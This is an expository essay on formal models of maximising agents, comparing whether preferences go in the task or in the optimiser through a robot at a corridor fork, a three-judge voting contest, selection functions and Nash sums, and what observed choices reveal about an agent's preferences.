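# Where preferences belong in formal models of maximising agents

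## Two ways to model an agent's preferences

A formal model of an agent is a mathematical description of something that makes choices, such as a shopper, a firm, a chess program or a robot. Economists and game theorists use such models to predict how people will respond to prices, rules and each other, and computer scientists use them to design programs that plan and learn. The components vary little between fields. The modeller lists the agent's options, describes what happens after each choice, and specifies which results the agent prefers.

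Most game theorists put an agent's preferences into the description of the situation, as a table of numbers, and assume that every agent picks the option with the highest number. The alternative is to describe the situation only by its physical results and put the preferences into the description of the agent. The choice is mostly a matter of notation for someone who already knows what the agent wants, but it matters more to an observer trying to infer this from the agent's behaviour, as an economist does with shoppers or an engineer does with a trained AI system.

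### A robot with two options

The definitions use a toy example, simplified from one in Cleo Nardo's *Game Theory without Argmax* (2023), an essay on modelling agents without assuming that they maximise utility. A robot at a fork in a corridor can go left or right, and each branch yields a paperclip, a happy human or nothing. An observer knows that the robot is maximising something, but not whether that is paperclips or happy humans. In Nardo's version, the robot's choice determines the state of everything it could ever affect.

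The robot chooses from a set of *options*, X = {left, right}. An *outcome* is what results in the world from a choice, described without saying how good it is. Here the set of outcomes is W = {paperclip, human, nothing}. The *outcome map* f gives the outcome that each option produces. With the paperclip on the left and the human on the right, f(left) = paperclip and f(right) = human. An engineer could work out f by walking down both branches, without knowing anything about the robot.

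The robot's preferences are a separate matter. A *utility function* v gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If the robot prefers a paperclip to a human and a human to nothing, we could write v(paperclip) = 2, v(human) = 1, v(nothing) = 0.

Two more terms describe how a choice comes about. A *task* is a function that assigns a *payoff* to each option, where "payoff" means whatever the task assigns, a number in some models and a physical outcome in others. An *optimiser* takes a whole task as its input and returns the set of options that the agent might choose. Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015), in *Higher-Order Game Theory*, call such a function a selection function and use it to model the players in games. The most familiar optimiser is argmax, which takes a task u with numerical payoffs and returns the options that score highest:

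argmax(u) = {x in X : u(x) ≥ u(x′) for every x′ in X}

The optimiser returns a set because options can tie. A model of this kind lists the possible choices without giving their probabilities, and an observer can refute it by seeing the agent choose something outside the set. Many other optimisers take the same input and return the same kind of output. Nardo lists one that picks the lowest payoff, one that accepts any option at least as good as a fixed default, and one that returns the same options whatever the task, which can model a rock.

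### The same calculation, bracketed differently

A modeller who puts *preferences in the task* combines f and v before applying the optimiser. The robot's task is then u = v∘f, so u(x) = v(f(x)) is the utility of option x's outcome. At the fork, u(left) = 2 and u(right) = 1. The optimiser is argmax for every robot, and here it returns {left}.

A modeller who puts *preferences in the optimiser* leaves the task as f, with paperclips, humans and nothing as its payoffs. Plain argmax has nothing to work on here, since a paperclip is neither more nor less than a human until someone supplies a ranking. So the modeller gives the robot an optimiser of its own, ψ, with v inside it:

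ψ(f) = argmax(v∘f)

Given f, this optimiser scores the outcome of each option with v and returns the options with the top score. At the same fork it also returns {left}. One line links the two models:

argmax(u) = argmax(v∘f) = ψ(f)

It holds for every f and every v, so no choice at a single fork could favour one model over the other.

The models do differ in whether two robots with different preferences face the same task. Suppose a second robot, with utility 2 for a human, 1 for a paperclip and 0 for nothing, reaches the same fork and goes right. If preferences are in the task, the robots choose differently because they face different tasks. The payoffs for left and right are (2, 1) for the paperclip-first robot and (1, 2) for the human-first robot, and both robots apply argmax. If preferences are in the optimiser, the robots face the same task f but have different optimisers.

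Swapping the two objects at the human-first robot's fork puts the human on the left and changes the payoffs there to (2, 1). A modeller who puts preferences in the task must then call the two robots' tasks identical, although left leads to a paperclip in one corridor and to a human in the other. Because of that difference, a modeller who puts preferences in the optimiser calls the tasks different.

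Nardo calls these the subjective account (preferences in the task) and the objective account (preferences in the optimiser). On the subjective account, the observer knows that the robot applies argmax but not which task it faces, whereas on the objective account the observer knows the task but not which optimiser the robot applies. The observer makes the same prediction on both accounts, that the robot will go left if it wants one thing and right if it wants the other. Nardo gives four reasons for preferring the objective account, but concedes that the distinction between the two is informal.

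The concession is fair, because the mathematics does not show whether a payoff is a physical quantity. If the branches of the corridor yielded money, a modeller could write 5 into the task to record that a branch yields 5 euros, without saying whether the robot wants money. The test is whether the payoffs already represent what the agent wants.

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, defined a game form as a game without utilities attached to the outcomes. The robot's outcome map is a game form with one player. Gibbard proved that, among voting and other procedures that do not involve chance, only trivial ones can guarantee, for every possible set of utilities, that each participant has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Because the theorem considers the same procedure under different utilities, the description of the procedure cannot include them. Miller (2007),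 in *Power in Game Forms*, generalises the point and recommends game forms over games for representing electoral systems and constitutions.

A modeller who uses selection functions can put the preferences in either the task or the selection function. In *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (2015), the utility function is the task that argmax receives, so the preferences are in the task. *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* (2014) models an agent that ranks three items in two ways, once with a number for each item and once with only the ranking, which is built into the selection function. The robot can also be modelled the second way. Its optimiser can return every option whose outcome ranks at least as high as the outcome of any other option, without using v.

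### The type of an agent

Both models have the form that Scott Garrabrant, in *(A → B) → A* (2018), calls the type of agency. In computer science, a function's type specifies what kind of input it takes and what kind of output it returns. If A is a set of actions and B a set of consequences, then A → B is the type of a function that gives the consequence of each action, and (A → B) → A is the type of something that takes such a function and returns an action. Garrabrant also reads the arrows causally, so that (A → B) → A describes acting on purpose, where the agent performs the action *because* it leads to the consequence.

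Garrabrant gives argmax as an example, with real numbers for B. (His type returns a single action, while the optimisers here return a set, to allow for ties.) But the type doesn't specify B, so it fits both models. Preferences are in the task if B consists of real numbers that already represent utilities, and in the optimiser if B consists of physical outcomes. Anyone who accepts Garrabrant's type as a description of agency still has to choose between these models.

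He also observes that the outer arrow must lose information. If B has more than one element, there are more functions from A to B than there are actions in A, so some different functions must lead to the same action. The robot, for example, has two options and three outcomes, which makes 3² = 9 outcome maps but only two options to choose from in response.

### Nine environments, one row at a time

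The table lists all nine maps, with the payoffs that v assigns and the choices open to the paperclip-first robot.

| Row | Left yields | Right yields | Payoffs u(left), u(right) | Robot may choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | paperclip | paperclip | 2, 2 | left or right |
| 2 | paperclip | human | 2, 1 | left |
| 3 | paperclip | nothing | 2, 0 | left |
| 4 | human | paperclip | 1, 2 | right |
| 5 | human | human | 1, 1 | left or right |
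| 6 | human | nothing | 1, 0 | left |
| 7 | nothing | paperclip | 0, 2 | right |
| 8 | nothing | human | 0, 1 | right |
| 9 | nothing | nothing | 0, 0 | left or right |

The entire last column specifies the optimiser ψ. Someone who watches the robot in one corridor sees only one row, or perhaps only part of one, since a single trial shows one choice rather than all the choices the robot might have made.

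Suppose the observer is in row 2 and sees the robot go left. An observer who assumes that the robot maximises some utility function can infer that v(paperclip) is at least as large as v(human). The two could be equal, because an indifferent robot might also have gone left. Seeing "left" in every repeated trial would make indifference unlikely, but it would not show where "nothing" belongs in the ranking. Counting ties, there are 13 ways to rank three outcomes, and 8 of them fit the single observation. The human-first robot differs from the paperclip-first robot only in rows 2 and 4, so an observer who sees only the other seven rows cannot tell them apart.

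Preferences are even harder to infer from behaviour if the observer does not assume maximisation. A robot that always turns left, regardless of the objects, behaves the same as the paperclip-first robot in rows 2, 3 and 6. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to change the environment. For instance, swapping the objects in row 2 gives row 4, where the paperclip-first robot turns right towards the paperclip and the other robot still turns left.

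The number of rows the observer needs depends on the same assumption. For a robot that maximises and is never indifferent between different outcomes, rows 2, 3 and 6 determine the whole table, because they compare each pair of different outcomes once. Sometimes two rows are enough, because a robot that ranks paperclip above human and human above nothing must rank paperclip above nothing. For an arbitrary optimiser, no row can be inferred from the other eight. It could return any of three non-empty sets of options in each row, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 possible optimisers that always return something, and only 13 of these come from a ranking of the outcomes.

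Those 13 have a *utility decomposition*, meaning that they consist of a fixed rule, here argmax, applied to a utility function over outcomes. Nardo defines v as a utility function of ψ exactly when ψ(f) = argmax(v∘f) for every outcome map f, so whether an agent has a utility function is something to discover about it. The always-left robot has none when outcomes are described as they are here. In row 1 both branches yield a paperclip, so any maximiser would allow both, but this robot allows only left. This condition is easy to check row by row when there are nine rows, but ten options and ten outcomes would give ten billion rows.

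### How far choices fix the numbers

Suppose that the robot's optimiser has a utility decomposition and that the observer has seen the entire table. The numbers 2, 1 and 0 are still arbitrary except for their order. If the robot gets each outcome for certain, then 1000, 1 and 0 would produce the same nine rows, as would 7, −3 and −4. Argmax depends only on whether one payoff is at least as large as another, so any strictly increasing transformation of v leaves every choice unchanged. Choices among certain outcomes therefore make v *identifiable*, meaning fixed by the available data, only up to a strictly increasing transformation.

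Economists once took this as a reason to stop measuring utility. *Rationality in Economics* recounts that Hicks and Allen rebuilt the theory of consumer demand in 1934 on preference orderings alone, treating all utility functions with the same ordering as equivalent. But an ordering alone doesn't always determine what an agent will choose when outcomes are uncertain. The robot with utilities 2, 1 and 0 for paperclip, human and nothing has the same nine-row table as a robot with utilities 10, 9 and 0. Suppose the right branch instead yields a human for certain, and the left branch yields a paperclip with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing. If both robots maximise expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by probability, the first compares 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 with 1 and goes left, while the second compares 0.7 × 10 = 7 with 9 and goes right.

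John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed a method for measuring utility with such gambles, which Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Preference* sets out step by step. We first pick two outcomes that the robot does not rank equally and give them any two numbers in the right order, say v(nothing) = 0 and v(paperclip) = 1. We then offer the robot a choice between a human for certain and a gamble that yields a paperclip with probability p and otherwise nothing, and vary p until the robot is indifferent. The gamble has expected utility p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so v(human) = p. The robot with utilities 2, 1 and 0 is indifferent at p = 0.5, and the robot with 10, 9 and 0 at p = 0.9.

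The two free choices at the start fix the rest of the scale. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that any two utility functions that represent the same preferences over lotteries in this way differ at most by a positive affine transformation, v′ = av + b with a above 0. Such a transformation preserves every comparison, because the expected value of av + b is a times the expected value of v, plus b. Schwarz likens utility to temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units, so a reading that is double another in Celsius (20 degrees and 10) is not double in Fahrenheit (68 and 50). Likewise, we can say that going from nothing to a human is half the improvement for the robot of going from nothing to a paperclip, but it is meaningless to say that the robot likes a paperclip twice as much as it likes a human.

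The method works only if the agent can compare any two lotteries and its preferences are transitive. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one must not reverse their order, and the agent must care only about the final probabilities of the outcomes, not the number of stages in the lottery. The last condition, continuity, rules out a robot that prefers a certain paperclip to a certain human but prefers the certain human to any gamble with even a slight chance of nothing. No value of p makes that robot indifferent between the certain human and the gamble, so the procedure never returns a number for the human, even though the robot's nine-row table is identical to the one above.

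Nardo derives the claim that an agent's utility function is unique up to positive affine transformation from the fact that argmax(v∘f) and argmax((av + b)∘f) are always equal. The equality is correct, but it shows only that affine changes preserve the argmax. When the outcomes are certain, many other changes also preserve it, and excluding them requires the lotteries.

The result also depends on the optimiser. As Schwarz explains, the measurement assumes that the agent follows the principle of expected utility and works out which utilities would account for its choices. Nardo notes that with a different rule in place of argmax, the freedom to rescale can disappear. For example, suppose a robot accepts any option whose utility is within 1 of the best available. With utilities 2, 1 and 0, it may go either way in row 2, but if we multiply the utilities by ten, it must go left. For a robot that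 accepts anything with a utility of at least 1, the zero point matters too, since adding 5 to every utility would make it accept even the outcome that had utility 0.

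## A voting contest modelled with payoffs and with selection functions

The robot at the fork acts alone. When several agents act at once, what each one gets depends on the others' choices, and a modeller who puts preferences in the task has to fit everyone's preferences into one table. Hedges and colleagues compare the two approaches on a small voting contest, a variant of the beauty contest that John Maynard Keynes used to describe investors who try to back whatever other investors will back.

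Three judges vote at the same time for contestant A or contestant B, and the contestant with the most votes wins. Judge 1 wants A to win. Judges 2 and 3 do not mind who wins, but each wants to have voted for the winner.

### Goals in the payoff matrix

Each judge has the options X = {A, B}, and the contest has two outcomes, "A wins" and "B wins". A utility function on these outcomes can represent judge 1's preferences, with utility 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins, but no such function can represent judge 2's. Judge 2 is satisfied if all three judges vote A, but dissatisfied if judge 2 votes B while the others vote A. A wins in both cases, so any function of the winner assigns them the same utility.

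The usual fix is to treat the whole *voting profile*, the list of all three votes, as the outcome. For example, ABB means that judge 1 votes A and the others vote B. For each of the eight profiles, the modeller works out who wins, checks whether judges 2 and 3 voted for the winner, and fills in the payoffs by hand.

| Profile | Winner | Judge 1's payoff | Judge 2's payoff | Judge 3's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
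| AAA | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AAB | A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ABA | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ABB | B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| BAA | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BAB | B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BBA | B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| BBB | B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every judge now maximises a number. A profile is a *Nash equilibrium* if no judge could get a higher payoff by changing only their own vote. AAB is not an equilibrium, because judge 3 would go from 0 to 1 by switching to A. ABB is an equilibrium, because judge 1 cannot change the winner, and if judge 2 or judge 3 switched to A, A would win and the judge who switched would still have voted for the winner. Checking every profile this way gives four equilibria, AAA, ABB, BAA and BBB.

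Eight profiles take a few minutes to tabulate, but five judges would produce 32 and twenty would produce over a million. Hedges and colleagues also point out that it becomes hard to infer the judges' motives from such a table.

### Goals in the judges

To put the preferences in the optimisers, we first define each judge's task as the function p that takes the judge's own vote x to the winner p(x), with the other two votes fixed. This function contains no preferences. If the other two judges both vote A, then A wins whatever the judge does, so p is constant, and likewise for B. If they split, the judge decides the contest and p(x) = x. The fourth function from X to X, which swaps A and B, never arises under majority rule, but it would if the contestant with fewer votes won.

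An optimiser, or *selection function*, has the type ε: (X → R) → P(X), where R is the set of payoffs and P(X) is the set of all subsets of X. A *quantifier* has the type φ: (X → R) → P(R), so it takes the same task but returns the acceptable payoffs instead of the acceptable options. The quantifier that goes with argmax is max, which returns the highest number itself. Any selection function gives us a quantifier if we collect the payoffs of its acceptable options:

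ε̄(p) = {p(x) : x in ε(p)}

These definitions came out of proof theory, the study of the structure of mathematical proofs. Bolt, Hedges and Zahn (2018), in *Sequential games and nondeterministic selection functions*, recount that Martín Escardó and Paulo Oliva first gave each player a quantifier that returns a single payoff, and later one that returns a set. Hedges and colleagues give each player a selection function instead. They define a game as one selection function for each player and an outcome function, which takes everyone's choices and returns the result. The outcome function contains the rules of the game, here majority voting, and the selection functions contain everything about the players.

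Judge 1's selection function is argmax under the ranking of A above B. It returns every vote whose winner ranks at least as high as the winner that the other vote would produce. For judges 2 and 3, Hedges and colleagues use a fixed-point operator. A *fixed point* of p is an option x with p(x) = x, which in this contest is a vote for someone who then wins:

fix(p) = {x in X : p(x) = x} if p has a fixed point, and X otherwise

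The second clause covers the reversed contest, where neither vote can match the winner, so the judge may cast either. The two kinds of judge behave as follows under majority rule.

| Other two votes | Winner if the judge votes A / votes B | Judge who wants A may vote | Judge who wants to match the winner may vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| both A | A / A | A or B | A |
| one each | A / B | A | A or B |
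| both B | B / B | A or B | B |

Suppose an observer knows that a judge has one of these two goals but not which. The observer can rule out the wish for A only if the judge votes B when the others split, in which case the judge's vote decides the contest. The observer can rule out the wish to match only if the judge votes against two others who agree, in which case the vote does not affect the result. The observer also has to know how the others voted, since a vote for A fits both goals in the first two rows but only the wish for A in the last.

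### Votes that lead to the same winner

Hedges and colleagues call a selection function *closed* if it treats options with the same payoff alike. Formally, if x is in ε(p) and p(x) = p(x′), then x′ is in ε(p) too. Judge 1's selection function is closed because it depends only on who wins. The fixed-point operator is not closed, because if the other two judges vote for A, A wins however judge 2 votes, but only a vote for A is acceptable.

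A quantifier is *context-independent* if its acceptable payoffs depend only on which payoffs are attainable, regardless of which options lead to them. A selection function is context-independent if its quantifier is. Judge 1 also meets this condition, since the acceptable winner is always the higher-ranked of those who could win.

*Higher-Order Decision Theory* gives an example of a selection function that is closed but context-dependent. A driver can reach one beach by one highway, a second by two and a third by three. The driver likes the beaches equally but worries about traffic jams, and so prefers the beach with the most routes. Any of the three highways to it will do, so the driver's selection function is closed. It is context-dependent because the driver would go to the first beach instead if it had three highways and the third had one, although the same beaches would be attainable.

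*A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* classes judges 2 and 3 as context-dependent, which is wrong by the paper's own definition when there are only two contestants. Only two possible tasks leave both contestants able to win, p(x) = x and the reversed contest. In the first, both votes are fixed points, so both winners are acceptable. In the second, there is no fixed point, so fix returns both votes and again both winners are acceptable. Adding a third contestant makes the classification correct. If every vote elects the contestant it names, all three winners are acceptable, but if a vote for A elects B, a vote for B elects A and a vote for C elects C, only C is acceptable. In the contest as described, then, judges 2 and 3 differ from judge 1 in not being closed, and Hedges and colleagues base their theorems about equilibria on closedness.

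### Six equilibria or four

Nash equilibrium carries over to selection functions in two ways. In a *quantifier equilibrium*, the actual winner is among the winners that each judge's quantifier accepts, given the other votes. In a *selection equilibrium*, each judge's actual vote is among the votes that their selection function accepts. We can read both off the table of votes above.

| Profile | Winner | Judges for whom the winner is unacceptable | Judges for whom their own vote is unacceptable |
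|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | A | none | none |
| AAB | A | none | 3 |
| ABA | A | none | 2 |
| ABB | B | none | none |
| BAA | A | none | none |
| BAB | B | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| BBA | B | 1 | 1 and 3 |
| BBB | B | none | none |

Six profiles are quantifier equilibria and four are selection equilibria, which matches the list that Hedges and colleagues published. The two concepts differ over AAB and ABA. In AAB, judges 1 and 2 vote A, so judge 3's only fixed point is A, and A is the only acceptable winner. A did win, so the quantifier condition holds, even though judge 3 voted B and wanted only to vote for the winner. A quantifier specifies which winners are acceptable, but not the votes that led to them.

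Hedges and colleagues prove that every selection equilibrium is a quantifier equilibrium, and that the two coincide when all the selection functions are closed. If the payoffs are numbers and every player applies argmax to their own, both are the same as Nash equilibrium. The two sets of equilibria can differ much more than they do in this contest. When all three judges want to match the winner, all eight profiles are quantifier equilibria, but only AAA and BBB are selection equilibria. With three "punks", judges who each want to be in the minority, all eight profiles are again quantifier equilibria, but only the six in which one judge differs from the other two are selection equilibria.

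The four selection equilibria of the original contest are also the four Nash equilibria of the payoff matrix, so the two models make the same prediction. Both therefore include BAA and BBB, in which judge 1 votes for B despite wanting A to win. *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* concedes that this is implausible. Judge 1 cannot change the result in either profile, and a closed selection function must treat votes with the same result alike.

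Hedges and colleagues conclude that selection functions can describe goals for which no utility function exists. That depends on what counts as an outcome. Suppose we record the judge's own vote along with the winner, and let v(vote, winner) be 1 if they are the same and 0 if not. Then

fix(p) = the options x in X that maximise v(x, p(x))

for every p, including the reversed contest, where both votes score 0 and both are therefore acceptable. This utility function is as short as the fixed-point operator, and it needs no changes for more judges or a different voting rule. Judges 2 and 3 have a utility decomposition if the outcome includes their own vote, and none if the outcome is only the winner. The hand-made table is laborious because it lists every profile separately, and a modeller can avoid that without giving up maximisation.

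*Higher-Order Decision Theory* discusses a different objection to enlarging the outcomes, made by Amartya Sen. Some people turn down profitable but illegal actions because they follow a rule. We can reproduce their choices with a utility function that subtracts enough from every illegally earned sum, but Sen calls such a preference "a devised construction", because it may lead to a result that the person does not desire in any sense. His objection has force in this case, but much less in the voting contest. A judge who wants to have voted for the winner cares about the pair of vote and winner, so the enlarged outcome describes this motive accurately.

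### The second most expensive wine

Judges 2 and 3 are maximisers under a richer description of the outcomes. Other selection functions do not maximise anything as obvious. In an example from both companion papers, a diner always orders the second most expensive wine on the menu. The options are the wines, and the task p gives their prices. The selection function returns every wine with the second-highest price. It is closed, since two wines at the same price are equally acceptable, and context-independent, since only the set of prices matters.

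Suppose that the menu has wines at 20, 30 and 45 euros. The diner orders the one at 30. If the restaurant runs out of the 45-euro wine, the diner orders the one at 20 and passes over the one at 30. No utility function of price alone could produce both orders, because the first requires 30 to score higher than 20 and the second requires the opposite. (The rule also needs an extra clause for a menu on which every wine costs the same, where no price is second highest.)

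*A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* concedes that we could describe the diner as a maximiser by redefining the preferences. For example, we could give a wine utility 1 if it is the second most expensive on its menu and 0 otherwise. The paper argues that the two models produce the same orders but describe different causes. The rewritten model assumes the diner is rational, while the selection function leaves open whether the order is a habit or part of a larger rational plan.

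An observer therefore cannot distinguish the two models by the wine orders alone. Once the utility of a wine may depend on the rest of the menu, the rewritten model matches the selection function on every possible menu. Evidence about the cause of the orders would have to come from elsewhere, such as how the diner reads the menu. The paper does not address that question. It discusses which model is more natural and presents no data on what diners do.

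### Translating the contest back into payoffs

A modeller can also turn any game of this kind into an ordinary payoff game. For each profile, each player receives 1 if their choice is in the set that their selection function returns, given everyone else's choices, and 0 otherwise. *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* proves that the Nash equilibria of the new game are exactly the selection equilibria of the old one, provided that no selection function returns the empty set.

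A profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when every player receives 1. If every player receives 1, nobody can do better, so the profile is an equilibrium. If some player receives 0, that player's selection function accepts at least one other choice. Switching to it leaves the others' choices unchanged, so the player still faces the same task and now receives 1, which means the original profile was not an equilibrium.

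The translation is useful because John Nash's theorem guarantees that a finite payoff game has an equilibrium if players may randomise, whereas a finite game with selection functions may have none. Suppose that judge 1 wants A, judge 2 wants B and judge 3 wants to match the winner. The translated game has an equilibrium in which judges 1 and 2 vote for their favourites and judge 3, whose vote decides the contest, tosses a coin with any bias. Selection functions as defined so far do not allow for coins. The translation also adds the assumption that players maximise the probability of having made an acceptable choice, since this is equivalent to maximising the average of payoffs of 1 and 0. The original selection functions did not imply this assumption.

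The rule discards some information about the judges' preferences. It gives judge 1 a payoff of 1 in BBB, because B wins whatever judge 1 does and both votes are therefore acceptable. Judge 1 also receives 1 in AAA, where the right contestant wins, so we can't tell from these two payoffs that judge 1 would rather be in AAA than in BBB. (The paper's table illustrating the rule has 0 for judge 1 in ABB and BBB, but those are the earlier hand-made payoffs, which happen to have the same equilibria.) We can still recover the preference for A from profiles in which judge 1 decides the contest, since judge 1 receives 1 in AAB and 0 in BAB. With more contestants, the rule would also discard the ranking of everything below the best attainable winner.

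The payoffs also apply to only one set of rules. If the organisers add a judge or change the voting system, the modeller has to apply the selection functions again and write a new table. Hedges and colleagues illustrate the benefit of modelling the rules separately from the players with a couple who each choose between the ballet and a football match. Both want above all to be together, and after that she prefers the ballet and he prefers football. The selection equilibria are for both to choose the ballet or both to choose football. Suppose they then agree that if he goes to the match and she is not there, he must join her at the ballet. This changes the outcome function but leaves the selection functions as they were. Both choosing football is no longer an equilibrium, because she can choose the ballet knowing that he will have to follow.

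However, a utility function over where the two of them end up would work just as well after the change of rules. For this purpose, the important thing is to keep the outcome function separate from the preferences. Selection functions enforce that separation, but so would the pair f and v that described the robot.

Hedges (2016) acknowledges in *Towards compositional game theory* that, without utilities, theorems that assume numerical payoffs and maximising players no longer apply, and he suspects that this may cover the vast majority of the literature on games. Strategic dominance, the idea that one strategy can be better than another whatever the other players do, also has no general definition for players with arbitrary selection functions.

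### Combining two maximisers

One reason Hedges gives for accepting this drawback is that two players who maximise perfectly typically form a system that does not. To make this claim precise, we need a way to combine two selection functions into one.

Escardó and Oliva had done this for players who move in turn. The second player's selection function gives a reply to every possible opening move, and the first player's selection function then chooses an opening move given those replies. Bolt and colleagues explain that if both players maximise and each selection function returns a single option, the result is the play of a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, in which every player's strategy is best from each point of the game onwards. They also show that when selection functions return sets, no way of combining them returns all the plays of such equilibria and nothing else.

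Nardo (2023), in *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 2]*, defines the *Nash sum* for players who move at the same time. It combines two optimisers into a single optimiser whose options are pairs of choices. Given a game, the combined optimiser returns every pair in which each player's choice is acceptable given the other's. These pairs are the selection equilibria. The combined optimiser has the same type as an individual one, so we can ask whatever we would ask about a single agent, including whether it has a utility function.

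In the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the Nash sum returns mutual defection, although both prefer mutual cooperation. The pair therefore cannot be maximising any utility function that rises whenever both prisoners are better off. In matching pennies, one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. One of them always wants to turn their coin over, so the Nash sum returns the empty set. Argmax over a finite set of options always returns at least one option, so this Nash sum of two maximisers cannot be the argmax of any utility function.

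The difficulty remains even when an equilibrium exists. Nardo describes two children, Angelica and Tommy, who each have a cookie and can either stay awake or sleep.

| | Tommy awake | Tommy asleep |
|---|---|---|
| Angelica awake | one cookie each | Angelica has both cookies |
| Angelica asleep | both in trouble | one cookie each |

Both children staying awake is an equilibrium, since Angelica would get into trouble if she fell asleep and Tommy would lose his cookie if he did. If both are asleep, they are not in equilibrium, because Angelica could wake up and take Tommy's cookie. In both cases the outcome is one cookie each. The Nash sum therefore accepts one pair of choices and rejects another with the same outcome, so it is not closed (Nardo's word for closed is "consequentialist"). Any optimiser with a utility function over outcomes is closed, so the pair has no such function, even though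 each child is a utility maximiser.

For the judges, we could restore a utility function by adding the judge's own vote to the outcome. The same repair fails for the children. Suppose we record who is awake along with who has the cookies, and then swap what happens in the two cells where only one child is awake. Angelica now gets both cookies if she sleeps while Tommy is awake, and both children get into trouble if she is awake while he sleeps. Both sleeping becomes the only equilibrium. The two cells with one cookie each have not changed, but a utility function for the pair would have to rank "both awake, one cookie each" above "both asleep, one cookie each" in the original game and below it in the altered one. An observer who mistook the children for a single agent would therefore not find such a utility function, even after watching every version of the game.

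## Arguments for separating preferences from the task, and a test with human subjects

Both ways of modelling preferences gave the same predictions at the fork and in the voting contest, so a modeller needs other reasons to choose between them. *Game theory without argmax part 1* gives four reasons for putting preferences in the optimiser. Nardo argues that this model matches the physical division between a robot and its surroundings, does not suggest that values exist in the environment, needs no real numbers, and lets an observer measure the task and the optimiser separately. The last reason matters most to someone trying to infer what an agent wants, and economists have run experiments relevant to it.

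### What the notation suggests

If preferences are in the optimiser, ψ corresponds to the physical robot, including everything specific to it, and f corresponds to the physical corridor. Putting preferences in the task instead makes the optimiser argmax for every robot, so it contains almost no information about any of them. Nardo objects that, read too literally, such a model implies that all agents are alike and behave differently only because their environments differ.

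This is a fair criticism of a modeller who keeps only the combined payoffs u = v∘f. But a modeller can also keep the robot apart from the corridor by writing down f and v separately and noting that v belongs to the robot, while still applying argmax to every robot. The physical division between robot and corridor is also less clean than the argument needs. In Nardo's version of the example, an outcome is a configuration of everything the robot's choice could affect, including the robot itself. The robot also responds to what it expects to find in each branch. If its expectations are wrong, the function it responds to is in its memory, not in the corridor.

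Nardo also argues against a literal reading in the case of values. In Nardo's view, the world contains paperclips and happy humans but no utilities. A table of utilities may suggest that utilities exist in the environment and that all rational agents seek them. Someone who believed this might conclude that all conflict is disagreement, or that the main obstacle to building a safe superintelligence is writing down a utility function.

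One reader commented on the essay that values are in the world, since they are in brains and computers. The same reader compared utility to the letter n in algebra, saying that a paperclip maximiser is one kind of utility maximiser just as 47 is one of the numbers n can stand for. This seems right to me as a matter of logic, because the utilities that von Neumann and Morgenstern defined only represent an agent's preferences. Nardo's argument is therefore a warning about a misreading, and gives no reason to think the model is false.

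### How many bits a utility takes

Nardo would also like game theory to do without real numbers, which are not part of the situation the model describes. Without them, a program can store the task f, with n options and m outcomes, as a lookup table of n × log₂(m) bits. The robot's corridor takes 2 × log₂(3), or about 3.2 bits. But a payoff that can be any real number may have infinitely many digits, so no physical computer could store every possible task with such payoffs.

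Another commenter called this comparison unfair. If the options and outcomes are finite, a utility function also needs only finitely many bits. If the outcomes vary continuously, a table of outcomes also needs infinitely many bits.

The robot example supports this. When the outcomes are certain, the numbers 0, 1 and 2 are enough to represent any of the 13 possible rankings, so u takes no more memory than f. Assuming maximisation also saves memory. Four bits can specify one of 13 rankings, but it takes 15 to specify one of the 19,683 optimisers that always return something. With ten options and ten outcomes, 27 bits can specify a ranking, while a table for an arbitrary optimiser needs about ten bits for each of ten billion rows. Nardo would store the optimiser as a program, which can be much shorter than its table. But the obvious short program for the paperclip-first robot contains a ranking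 and an instruction to choose the top-ranked outcome, which together are a utility decomposition.

Real-valued utilities matter more when the outcomes are lotteries. But probabilities are also real numbers, so moving the preferences into the optimiser would still leave real numbers in that model.

### Measuring the task and the optimiser separately

The measurements of f and ψ don't rely on each other. An engineer can find f by walking down both branches or, Nardo adds, by inspecting the robot's own model of the world. An experimenter can find ψ by placing the robot in different corridors and recording what it does.

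Nardo argues that an experimenter cannot find the optimiser if the preferences are in the task. The experimenter would have to vary u, but u contains the robot's preferences, which the experimenter does not control. Nardo also doubts that saying a robot has the utility function u means anything without presuming that the robot maximises u.

Suppose that an observer may choose new payoffs for each of the nine corridors. The observer writes (1, 0) for a corridor where the robot only ever goes left, (0, 1) where it only goes right, and (1, 1) where it does both. Argmax then returns exactly what the robot did. All 19,683 optimisers fit, so the statement "this robot is a maximiser" rules out no behaviour.

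If the payoffs in every corridor must come from a single utility function over paperclips, humans and nothing, only 13 optimisers fit, about one in 1,500, so the statement can be false. For example, a robot that chooses a paperclip over a human, a human over nothing, and nothing over a paperclip does not maximise any such function.

The statement is testable because v stays the same while f changes. A modeller can require this with the preferences in either place, since argmax(v∘f) with a fixed v allows the same 13 optimisers. Nardo's argument therefore succeeds against a model that records only u, but not against one that records f and v separately and combines them afterwards.

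Even with v fixed, one choice in each corridor can never refute maximisation, because the robot might be indifferent among all three outcomes. To test it, the experimenter can either repeat each trial or assume that the robot is never indifferent between different outcomes. Under this second approach, one run through the six corridors whose two branches have different contents is enough for a test. The run has 2⁶ = 64 possible results, and only six fit a maximiser, one for each strict ranking of the outcomes. A robot that tossed a fair coin at every fork would fail with probability 58/64, or about 91%.

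The robot must also stay the same between trials. If it learns from one corridor to the next, or remembers what it has already collected, the rows describe several different optimisers.

Nardo concedes that the placement of preferences made little difference in most past applications, because the modeller already knew that White wants to checkmate Black or that consumers want cheaper goods. In AI safety, the preferences are a large part of what researchers don't know.

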